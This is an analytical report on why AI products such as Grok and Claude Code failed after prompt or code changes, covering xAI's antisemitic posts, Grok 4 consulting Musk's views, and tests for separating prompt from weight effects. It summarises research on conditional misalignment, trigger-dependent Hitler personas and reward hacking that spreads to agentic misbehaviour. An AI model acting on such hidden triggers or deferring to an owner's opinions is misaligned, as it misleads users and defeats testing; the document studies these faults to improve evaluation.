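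Both sides could be right, because Lim described what had changed just before the posts, while the House members were asking what had made such posts possible. If the weights stayed the same, they can't explain why Grok behaved so differently on July 8. But the old instructions may have brought out latent behaviour, which a model's weights make possible but which rarely appears until some context triggers it.

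Lim also claimed that the posts "stemmed not from the underlying Grok language model itself". This stronger claim doesn't follow from the fact that nobody had altered the model.

In a weak sense, the House members' suspicion is true of almost any chatbot. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who once worked at Twitter, explained in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a model can mimic hateful text if its pre-training data included such text, and most large models' data probably did. How easily a model starts to imitate that text matters more, and depends largely on its training. It might take a determined attack, or only a hostile thread and a few lines about tone.

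### What the letters left open

The House members' phrase about filters probably came from Grok. Their letter quotes posts in which the bot said that "Elon's recent tweaks" had turned down its "woke filters". xAI, however, described accidentally adding instructions rather than removing filters. A model that becomes hateful when engineers remove a restraint was hateful by default, whereas one that becomes hateful when they add an instruction may behave that way only when told to. The July lines are hard to classify because telling a bot that it is not afraid to offend people both adds an instruction and loosens a restraint.

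The House members also asked what xAI had altered before July 4, when Musk announced that it had improved Grok "significantly". Lim's denial covered only "this incident", and Jewish Insider reports no answer about the earlier improvement. If xAI had retrained Grok in June and left it alone in July, her denial would be accurate even though the weights were new. In another letter, which Sen. John Hickenlooper's office released, members of Congress asked what xAI does to keep antisemitic content out of its training sets, which a denial of recent changes doesn't address either.

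Messing thought a change in training was a more likely explanation than a line in the prompt. If only a single system prompt kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, he said, that was like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. But he was discussing the July 6 line about politically incorrect claims, and xAI had not yet disclosed the eleven appended instructions. xAI's later ablation, which presumably kept the weights fixed, is better evidence that the instructions mattered.

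In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, newsletter writer Max Read suspected that a badly worded prompt and new training data had both contributed. He also reported a theory from Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, that xAI had moved the bot on X to Grok 4 before announcing that model. Early in the episode, the bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as though it were Musk, and Grok 4 later showed an unusual interest in Musk's opinions. If Walls was right, the bot's weights had changed. However, one odd reply is weak evidence, and Lim wrote that the underlying model "remained unaffected throughout".

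### Two models, two prompts

To separate the two influences, engineers can run two models under two prompts each, using the same user messages every time. Suppose they count how often each model misbehaves and get these invented results:

| | Old prompt | New prompt | Effect of the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1% | 8% | +7.9 points |
| Model B | 0.1% | 0.3% | +0.2 points |

The difference between the two prompt effects is called the interaction:

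(8 − 0.1) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 7.7 percentage points.

The new prompt raises model B's rate of misbehavior slightly and model A's far more, so most of the misbehavior in the table requires both the new prompt and A's weights. If B's rate had also risen to 8 percent, the interaction would be zero, and the prompt would be enough to cause the failure in either model. If A had misbehaved in 8 percent of replies under both prompts while B stayed at 0.1 percent, the fault would lie in A's weights.

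Either fix would work here. Restoring the old prompt brings A's rate back to 0.1 percent, and keeping the new prompt but replacing A with B brings the rate down to 0.3 percent. But restoring the prompt leaves A's weakness in place, and some other prompt might expose it.

A sample of 1,000 replies in each of the four conditions would be enough to detect an interaction this large. The engineers would expect about 80 bad replies from A under the new prompt and between one and three in each of the other conditions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the interaction would run from about 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points. The low rates would be much less certain, because a model that misbehaves in 0.1 percent of replies has a 37 percent chance of producing no bad replies in 1,000 tries.

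Choosing model B is harder. If B comes from another company, a large interaction shows that the two models differ but not which part of their training caused the difference. The best choice is a version of A saved before the training under suspicion. For Grok, that would mean comparing the model that ran on X on July 8 with the version xAI had before its July 4 improvement. Engineers would give both versions the same hostile threads, with and without the eleven old instructions. Lim denies in the letter that the weights changed recently, and xAI's ablation compared prompts, apparently on a single model, but neither source includes results for a second model.

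The engineers must also check what each model actually receives. *Alignment fine-tuning induces conditional misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which the researcher left the system prompt empty and the model's own software inserted a default one, which identified the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. The results of a test "without a system prompt" may therefore depend on a default prompt.

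### The New York Times's test of Grok

The New York Times ran the closest thing to this test on Grok. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API. They gave the model system prompts xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) says the reporters analysed thousands of responses.

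The prompts clearly changed some answers. When the reporters asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with its May 16 prompt declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. On July 8, Grok also called the number of genders "potentially infinite", but by July 11 it was dismissing that idea as "subjective fluff" and saying there were only two.

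By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports the same split. The Decoder says only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which understates the shift to the left.

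The counts alone are weak evidence of a general shift to the right. If 22 answers had moved right and 14 left, for example, 36 flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The pattern by topic is more informative. The same instructions apparently moved economic answers one way and social answers the other. What the model had learned about each subject could explain this difference, but so could the wording of the questions.

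The reporters also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without its editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that xAI's editorial choices caused the public bot's slant. The difference in answers is good evidence that the prompts mattered, if both versions used the same weights.

In these comparisons, the Times varied Grok's prompt but did not give its old prompts to a second model. If ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers shifted just as much under those prompts, the result would be little evidence of anything specific to Grok's weights. The reporters also used the API rather than the bot on X, so the test left out the other users' posts that surrounded Grok's answers in July.

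*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares two releases of Grok using the same script. Researchers played users with different political identities and held 250 conversations about abortion with each release, Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. When the user was strongly liberal, Grok 3 took a position in 4 percent of its first answers and 56 percent of its third answers, while Grok 4.3 took one in 34 percent of its first answers and 30 percent of its third. The positions also differed, averaging 9.18 on the researchers' stance scale in Grok 3's third answers and 3.93 in Grok 4.3's.

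Such a large difference for identical messages suggests that the releases differ in their weights. But the averages rest on only 28 and 15 answers, and a single AI judge scored them. The Grok 3 conversations came from an archive, and xAI may have changed other things between releases. This comparison also cannot be combined with the Times's to complete the table, because the models and questions were different.

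### Models that look safe until the prompt changes

Researchers have run the full test on models they deliberately made faulty. Earlier experiments had shown that a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user can become broadly harmful, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, even though its new training contained only code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when developers try to prevent it by mixing the bad examples with good ones.

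Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversation, and repeated the training with different random seeds. They then asked the model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each, and AI judges scored the answers. The model answered either with no system prompt or with one that told it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, the way a program stores text. The prompt did not ask for anything harmful.

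After extra training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time with the coding system prompt and less than 0.4 percent of the time without it. The original GPT-4o gave none even with the prompt. At least 21.9 percentage points of the 22.3 percent rate therefore required both the training and the prompt.

Training on a larger share of insecure code made surprisingly little difference. At 90 percent insecure code, the rate with the coding prompt was 25.0 percent, and the model still appeared normal without it. GPT-4.1 was more susceptible. Its rate with the prompt was 31.2 percent after training on 20 percent insecure code and 43.3 percent after training on 90 percent. Its rate without the prompt stayed below 2.1 percent.

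A user's message can also trigger the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but gave none when the user said they were bored on a road trip. This is relevant to Grok because its input included strangers' posts.

One experiment closely resembles the July incident. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while a system prompt told it to be "a malicious, evil assistant". This technique, inoculation prompting, is meant to teach the model to connect the bad behaviour with the instruction, so that the model won't behave that way when the instruction is absent. They then tested the model with other system prompts. One consisted of two of the three lines that xAI blamed, as Willison reproduces them: the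 line about not being afraid to offend and the line about reflecting a post's tone.

When given the two lines that xAI blamed, the inoculated models showed especially high rates of misalignment. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not. Only training separated these models, so the lines alone did not cause the misalignment.

This supports the House members' suspicion but doesn't prove it. The researchers asked general questions, whereas Grok was replying to hateful threads. They left out xAI's third line, about being engaging, and the other eight old instructions. An ordinary GPT-4.1 might also have behaved badly if given all eleven lines and a thread full of antisemites. Anyone could test this roughly by giving the instructions and some of the July threads to several current models. If most of them stayed civil, Lim's claim that the posts did not stem from the model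 would be hard to defend.

Triggers can also be difficult to guess. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. An inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When they later asked the model its name, using the format of those 90 examples, it almost always said Hitler if that prompt was present. It also did so at substantial rates when the prompt told it never to adopt unexpected characters. An operator who writes a line to forbid a behaviour could therefore trigger it.

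The results also varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random seeds. When prompted to be funny while roleplaying, some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so 90 percent of the time.

### How much this says about commercial models

These models had unusually bad training. Dubiński and colleagues call their setup a toy one because it used small amounts of supervised training and no reinforcement learning. No commercial developer would knowingly make a fifth of its training examples harmful, and nothing public shows that xAI did. It is unclear whether or how xAI used the "politically incorrect" statements that Musk had requested from X users. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI had published no system cards describing its models' training data and alignment methods.

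The effect also shrank when the training looked more like commercial practice. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 trained on another model's answers gave misaligned answers 21.6 percent of the time under its exact training prompt. When it was trained on its own answers, the rate was 11.6 percent, and similar prompts no longer triggered misalignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers with written reasoning cut the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations was even more effective for GPT-4o models that had learned only from insecure code. They then gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time with the coding prompt, though this was still ten times the rate without it.

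However, commercial developers use the same remedies. Harmful examples that slip into a large training set are always mixed with harmless ones, and Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues also cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues that was much closer to real production. The models in that experiment learned to cheat on programming tasks and became misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat conversations removed the misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained when the models worked as agents.

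The artificial models show that a model can behave well under one prompt and have a serious fault under another. They don't show how common such faults are in commercial models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder example. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit was strongest when users chose a "Nerdy" personality, which gave the model a system prompt asking for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

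Training spread the habit, and the Nerdy prompt made it more noticeable, which is why those figures point to the prompt. OpenAI found that a reward it had used to train the Nerdy personality favoured answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked. During training, creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

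In this case, the size of the interaction also depends on the scale engineers use. Suppose training doubles the rate of goblins from 4 to 8 percent with the Nerdy prompt, and from 0.05 to 0.1 percent without it. The interaction is 3.95 percentage points, which looks like a fault that only one prompt exposes. But the rate doubled under both prompts, so training had the same proportional effect. Percentage points are better for estimating how many users will see a bad answer, while ratios or log-odds are more useful for finding the cause. The invented models A and B show an interaction on both scales, and the new prompt multiplies A's odds of misbehaving by about 87 but B's by only 3.

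GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the mentions of goblins and other creatures, so staff added an instruction to Codex to suppress them. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, for users who want the mentions back. A prompt can therefore hide a fault that came from the weights, so stopping a behaviour by editing the prompt does not show that the prompt caused it.

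### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

xAI faced a similar problem days after the antisemitic posts. When users asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's first. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, described asking it whom it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict and requesting a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas, noted in its reasoning that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel".

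Other people also saw Grok 4 check Elon Musk's views. In an example from Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, Grok wrote that "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed that Grok consulted his positions when asked about colonising Mars. But according to The Decoder, it did not look up his views when asked about the best type of mango.

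No published instruction told Grok to do this. Willison got the model to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk's views. The prompt did tell Grok to search for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" on controversial questions. It also allowed Grok to reveal its instructions to users who asked, so Willison thought a hidden line about Musk was less likely. A secret instruction is still possible, because Grok's answers about Musk had already softened that spring even though xAI said the prompt had not changed.

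Willison's best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used Musk's opinions as a guide to its own. Grok's response changed greatly with the wording of the question. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, it wrote a long comparison of both sides, even though he had asked for a single word. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine".

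Read also suggested that Grok may have taken the word "stakeholders" in its prompt to include Musk, or that its training data may have contained many articles comparing it to him. In the first case, an ordinary instruction interacted badly with what the model had learned, while in the second the tendency was already in the weights.

xAI's own explanation was close to Willison's. It said that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. On July 13, a comment in the updated prompt said that this was not the desired policy and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". With that comment, xAI acknowledged that at least part of the fault lay in the weights, three days or less after it had blamed the antisemitic posts on instructions alone.

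xAI changed the prompt first. By July 15, it had added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025) found a separate edit in which xAI told Grok to avoid searching the web or X when users asked about its identity or preferences, and to trust its own knowledge instead. xAI later added "even when asked" to that instruction.

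Outsiders could test Willison's guess by running Grok 4 through the API with and without the opening sentence of its prompt, which identifies the model as Grok 4, built by xAI. They could then do the same with another company's model that can search X. If both models searched for Musk's views only when the sentence was present, the sentence would be enough to cause the habit. If only Grok did, training must have contributed. If Grok kept searching for his views without the sentence, deleting the sentence would not have solved xAI's problem.

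## Why do these failures pass testing and come back?

Lily Lim told members of the House that xAI runs "extensive evaluations" before any update to Grok, Jewish Insider reported. Yet Grok praised Hitler the day after an update. The July fault was in code that added text to the model's input. Lim wrote that it was in "the bot's integration layer on X" and that other services using the same model were unaffected. If so, extensive evaluations of the model alone would have missed the fault, even if xAI had run them while the bot was posting.

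### Each repair closed one route

xAI's repairs in 2025 each dealt with the way the latest fault had got in. It deleted February's line, and after May it promised that employees could no longer change the prompt without review. In July the harmful instructions arrived through a code update instead. xAI has not suggested that anyone bypassed review that time, so the new checks may have worked as designed and still missed the problem.

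Deprecated code, which engineers no longer rely on but often leave in the program, makes this easy to miss. Suppose an old function adds eleven lines to the prompt, but a setting keeps it switched off. If an update changes that setting, the reviewer sees one altered line of code and none of the eleven prompt lines, because their wording hasn't changed. xAI did not describe its code in this much detail. A reviewer could catch any fault of this kind by comparing the complete text the model receives before and after an update.

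xAI told users that it had removed the deprecated code and "refactored the entire system", according to Engadget. That prevents those eleven lines from returning. It doesn't prevent some other forgotten code from doing the same thing.

In a letter released by Sen. John Hickenlooper's office, members of Congress asked xAI whether it had followed its usual process for the May and July updates and whether its tests had given any warning. Lim answered the separate House letter in August and promised more testing before release, but Jewish Insider reports no details of those tests. xAI may also have had few people to run them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025.

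### Testing something other than the product

According to Anthropic, the bug that kept deleting Claude's reasoning got past several human and automated code reviews, tests of single components and of the whole program, and everyday use by staff. Anthropic gives three reasons it was hard to find. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, a condition that automated tests don't reproduce unless someone writes them to. An unrelated server-side experiment that only staff received made the bug harder to reproduce. And a change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the public version.

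Many staff were also using a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, so their experience was weak evidence about the version customers had. Anthropic has since promised that more staff will use the exact public build.

Anthropic also reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew which changes to check. It also did not report how often Opus 4.7 flags harmless changes, which matters because a reviewer that flags every change would have found the bug too.

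Anthropic's tests before release showed no regressions from the prompt line that limited Claude's answers. A 3 percent drop appeared only in the broader set of tests it used after users complained. The first set may have lacked the kind of task on which the line hurt Claude's performance, or been too small to show the drop. Anthropic did not publish the size of either set.

### How many trials are enough?

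Small declines take a surprising number of trials to detect. Suppose Claude Code completes 70 percent of some set of tasks with the old prompt and 67 percent with the new one. Engineers usually want an 80 percent chance of noticing a real decline, called 80 percent power, while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If they use separate tasks for each version, the number of trials per version is about

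n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,750.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent power. With only 500 tasks per version, the engineers would have about a 17 percent chance of detecting the decline. A clean result would therefore be likely whether or not the line did harm.

Running the same tasks with both versions is more efficient. If the two versions get different results on a tenth of the tasks, about 870 tasks are enough. A large company can run that many, though each task may take an agent many minutes.

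Finding which line caused a decline takes more test tasks than detecting the decline. Eleven lines form 55 pairs and 2,048 possible subsets, counting the full set and the empty one. The table assumes separate tasks for each version of the prompt and the same 3-point decline.

| What engineers want to know | Versions to run | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| Did the whole change do harm? | 2 | 7,500 |
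| Does removing any single line help? | 12 | 45,000 |
| Does removing any line or pair help? | 67 | about 250,000 |
| What does every subset do? | 2,048 | about 7.7 million |

Engineers can avoid many of these trials by removing a random half of the lines in each run. With about 7,500 runs, they could estimate the average effect of every line, and with about 30,000, they could detect a pair of lines that changed each other's effect by 3 points.

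More comparisons also bring more false alarms. If eleven lines are harmless and engineers test each one independently with a 5 percent false-positive rate, they have a 43 percent chance of wrongly blaming at least one. Anthropic's 3 percent drop came from one evaluation among several, so it could partly be luck, although it appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

If a fault occurs in only 1 of every 10,000 replies, the chance of seeing none in n trials is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 30,000. So engineers need about 30,000 clean trials to rule out a higher rate with 95 percent confidence. Even at 1 in 10,000, a bot that writes a million replies a day would produce about 100 faulty ones.

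The trials must also resemble real use. xAI would have learned almost nothing about hostile threads from thirty thousand polite questions about history. But a fault as strong as July's may show up in very few trials of the right kind. If hateful replies had appeared in 74 percent of runs, as in the earlier invented example, ten runs would almost certainly have produced one. To catch the fault, xAI would have needed the complete prompt and a few hostile threads, which suggests that its tests lacked one or the other, or that nobody ran them on this update.

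### The grader has a prompt too

No one can read 30,000 replies quickly, so companies use a second model to grade them. The grader's verdicts also depend on its instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' replies to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same replies under twelve prompts, all with the same definition of harm.

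DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent depending on the grader's prompt, although the replies themselves were the same. The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference is 20.4 to 28.7 percentage points. Whether a prompt asked for a verdict on each claim or for one overall judgment mattered less than ordinary wording. Three of the prompts gave the grader an expert role and told it to check each claim. DeepSeek V3 scored 13.3 percent under the one that called the grader an "expert in AI safety assessment" and 33.3 percent under the one that called it a "seasoned content safety specialist". Other words in these prompts also differed, so the job title may not be the cause.

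The effect was much smaller for some models, such as GPT-4.1, whose rate moved by only 2.1 points. Most of the disagreement came from copyright requests, where the measured rate varied by 39.6 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4. The rate for harassment, the category closest to Grok's posts, did not vary at all because the grader found no harmful replies there under any prompt. The experiment therefore can't show how well graders agree about hateful text when a model produces it.

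Zhang had no human labels to show which prompt was right, and used one benchmark and one reply per request. Even so, the results suggest that changing a grader's prompt between two releases could make a product appear to improve by 20 points when it hasn't. Keeping the grader fixed avoids this, though a lenient grader will still miss the same faults in both versions.

### Prompts that keep changing

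A test result applies only to the prompt that engineers tested, and prompts change often. Patsakis and colleagues counted 1,300 to 1,400 changed words per release in Anthropic's published prompts. Because they counted each replaced word twice, the changes amount to between a fifth and nearly half of a typical recent prompt.

The researchers also examined the contents of 407 leaked, reconstructed or official prompts from 62 vendors. About 58 percent of the words they classified were about tools and procedures, and about 5 percent were about safety. Of the 4,725 most forceful lines, which used words such as "NEVER" or "IMPORTANT", 639 concerned tools and 56 concerned harmful content.

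Someone who edits a line about tools or tone may see no reason to run safety tests. A company that tests only edits to its safety rules would have released the three lines that xAI blamed in July without testing them.

The percentages are rough. A simple program sorted each paragraph into one category by its vocabulary, and a check of 48 paragraphs, also automated, found it right 73 percent of the time. Most of the prompts are unverified leaks, and 341 of the 407 files had no near-copy in another collection to compare them with. Safety instructions can also be important even when they make up a small share of the words, since one sentence can forbid a whole class of answers.

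Many of the prompts also contained details that can go out of date, such as dates, links, version numbers and model names. A leaked prompt for Claude Cowork had 922 of these details in 34,900 words, of which 753 were mentions of just 15 model names. Each of those names may need updating when Anthropic releases a new model, and an editor can easily miss one.

Instructions can also work against each other. The researchers found that 286 files asked for both brevity and thoroughness, and 85 told the model both to ask clarifying questions and not to. Fifteen combined a safety policy with language about unrestricted content. These instructions don't necessarily contradict each other, because a prompt may sensibly ask for short chat messages and long reports. Still, an editor who strengthens one instruction may weaken the other without noticing. Anthropic's word limit did roughly this if it shortened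 notes that helped Claude with its work.

Vendors also reuse each other's prompts. More than half of the five-word sequences in the prompt for RooCode, a programming agent developed from the open-source program Cline, also appear in Cline's prompt. Half of the sequences in one of Tencent's prompts match Cline's too. A faulty line could spread between products this way, and fixing the original would not automatically fix the copies. Patsakis and colleagues did not report a case of this.

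### Which remedies help?

After the April decline, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue its line-by-line ablations. This addresses the April failure well, because the harmful line was in the prompt and a broader test exposed it. Testing each model separately also makes sense because a line written for Opus 4.7 had reached two older models. Anthropic says it will now restrict such lines to the model they are meant for.

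Line-by-line ablation is weaker against a fault like July's. Engineers can remove only the lines they know about, and if they test the official prompt file, they miss text that other code adds later. xAI's ablation worked because its engineers already knew something was wrong and had found the eleven lines. Before a release, comparing the complete input takes less work and would catch more.

For changes that might make Claude less capable, Anthropic also promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", during which a change runs for a while before wider release. Gradual release limits the damage from a fault that no test has found. At full release, the bot that writes a million replies a day with a fault in 1 of every 10,000 would produce about 300 bad replies in three days. If the company gives the change to 1 percent of traffic for those three days, it should expect about three, with a 95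 percent chance of at least one, which someone still has to recognise as bad.

Keeping a random group of users on the old settings helps detect a decline in quality mainly by giving engineers a comparison. Anthropic had trouble separating early complaints from normal variation in feedback. With such a group, its engineers could have compared users on the old and new settings during the same week, when news and online arguments about Claude Code would have affected both.

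Gradual release works less well for a public bot. Even if a change affects only a small share of Grok's replies, everyone on X can see them, and users who see one hateful answer will try to get more. The failure rate on the first day may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on the second. Automatically blocking hateful replies before Grok posts them would help more. In July, xAI announced that it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts, which suggests that the existing safeguards had been inadequate.

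Human review helps against careless or unauthorised edits like those of February and May. It can't be the only protection, because reviewers have to predict how a model will respond to a sentence, and experts are bad at this. Few people reading "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" would have expected it to discourage refusals.

### Did xAI's published prompts match the live ones?

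The published prompts do not always match the live ones, as the missing "tell it like it is" line showed. xAI was updating the repository by hand, so Willison proposed that the software publish each prompt automatically when it goes live.

Automatic publication would prevent delays and forgotten uploads. But if the software had published only the main prompt file, it would have missed the July instructions, which came from elsewhere in the code. To be sure of including them, xAI would have had to publish the complete prompt its software assembled, with users' posts removed.

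The repository's coverage did improve. By November 2025 it included prompts for Grok's website, its bot on X, the feature that explains posts, and text that xAI adds for its API customers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025). In that survey, xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their leading products, while the other six companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) published none. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had still not done so by March 2026, according to Chan's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

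Anthropic's published prompts cover only its web and mobile apps, so the April line in Claude Code's prompt would not have appeared in them. They also omit most tool instructions. Patsakis and colleagues compared five pairs of official and leaked prompts and found that safety took up 34.5 percent of the words in the official versions and 8.9 percent in the leaked ones. Reading only the official versions would give a misleading idea of what the model receives.

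Publishing system prompts has helped outsiders diagnose failures more than prevent them, because readers can object to a prompt but only the company can test it in the product. Users caught the February line about Musk by reading Grok's instructions. But the line about politically incorrect claims, added on July 6, was public for more than a day before xAI withdrew it.

### Do any rules cover prompt changes?

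The European Union's rules and US federal purchasing policy both touch on system prompts, but neither requires a company to test or disclose every edit.

The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can show that they comply with those rules by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Companies that sign its safety chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models, must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, including "the system prompt". They don't have to publish the report in full.

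The code does not specify which prompt a company must provide when one model serves several products. Chan, a policy researcher, argues for an interpretation that requires the prompts in use for all of the company's own products. He suggests that the AI Office could compare submitted prompts with leaked ones, or ask how a company prevents unauthorised changes.

Under the code, a company must update its report when something materially undermines its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Examples include new tools, more computation per answer, and a material change in how products use the model. If a deliberate change to the model makes the update necessary, the company must finish a full risk assessment before releasing that change. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, it must also send a new report at least every six months, with some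 exceptions.

Whether a prompt edit counts as a change to the model therefore matters. It would not count under the legal definition that Sun and colleagues proposed, which excludes system prompts from the model. The code also addresses systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over AI. Chan notes that deleting an instruction to refuse questions about such weapons might qualify. A prompt line that makes Claude slightly worse at programming almost certainly would not.

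The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is more relevant to Grok's posts. Very large platforms such as X must assess the risks of their services every year and before they introduce functions with a critical impact on those risks. On January 26, 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had done this for Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The investigation came after Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok.

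The investigation was still open in early December 2026. Its outcome may show whether X should have assessed Grok as part of the platform, but a finding about whole functions might not apply to a few new lines in a prompt. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the Commission placed ChatGPT under the act's stricter rules on August 31, so the question now affects OpenAI too.

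*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires U.S. federal agencies buying language models to ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and model cards. Agencies may also ask for system prompts and the kinds of output that filters block. According to a footnote, they should consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds "enhancements, features, or components". Rewording an instruction already in the system prompt would probably not trigger such a requirement unless the contract explicitly mentioned prompt changes.

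## Are these failures quicker to correct than failures in the weights?

The damage from a fault that gets past testing and review depends partly on how quickly the company can correct it. Faults in the product layer don't always end sooner than faults in the weights, even though deleting a line from a prompt takes minutes and training a model takes weeks. Gemini went about six months without generating pictures of people after a product-layer fault, whereas OpenAI replaced an overly flattering model within five days.

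### Where the time went

Correcting a failure has five stages: noticing it, finding the cause, stopping the harm, making a lasting repair and checking that the repair works. The order can vary, since a company can stop the harm by switching the product off before anyone knows the cause.

| Failure | Active for | What ended it | Lasting repair | What took longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts, 2025 | About 16 hours | xAI switched off the bot on X | xAI deleted the old instructions and reworked the code; the bot was back by July 12 | Finding the cause, up to four days |
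| Claude Code's lower default effort, 2026 | 34 days | Anthropic raised the default | The same step | Deciding that the change was a mistake |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning, 2026 | 15 days | Anthropic released a corrected program | The same step | Finding the cause, over a week |
| Claude Code's word limit, 2026 | 4 days | Anthropic removed the line | The same step | Noticing the decline |
| Gemini's false pictures, 2024 | About 3 weeks | Google paused pictures of people | A new image model and new tests, about six months after the pause | Making the repair |
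| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | About 5 days | OpenAI edited the prompt, then restored an older model | New training and new tests | Making the repair |

xAI and Google could act before they understood the fault, because each could turn off one feature. Anthropic had no sensible way to do that. Switching off Claude Code would have hurt programmers far more than a forgetful agent did, so the bug stayed live until engineers had found it. That is largely why a mild fault lasted 15 days and a severe one 16 hours.

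xAI might have been faster still. In May 2025 it had promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock. But according to the statement that Engadget quotes, staff observed July's bad replies on the morning after the late-evening update. The shutdown came between three and nine hours later, depending on what counts as morning. xAI did not give a time for the first bad reply, so the delay doesn't prove that nobody was watching overnight. The company later added "observability systems", tools that show engineers what a running product is doing, and new checks before release, News From The States reported.

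Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default effort setting on purpose, so nobody had to search for the cause of the failure. The lower default still lasted 34 days, because the company first tried to make the setting easier to change and restored the old default only after hearing from more customers. The word limit lasted four days, partly because engineers happened to be removing lines from the prompt already to investigate the earlier complaints. Without that investigation, a 3 percent decline could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

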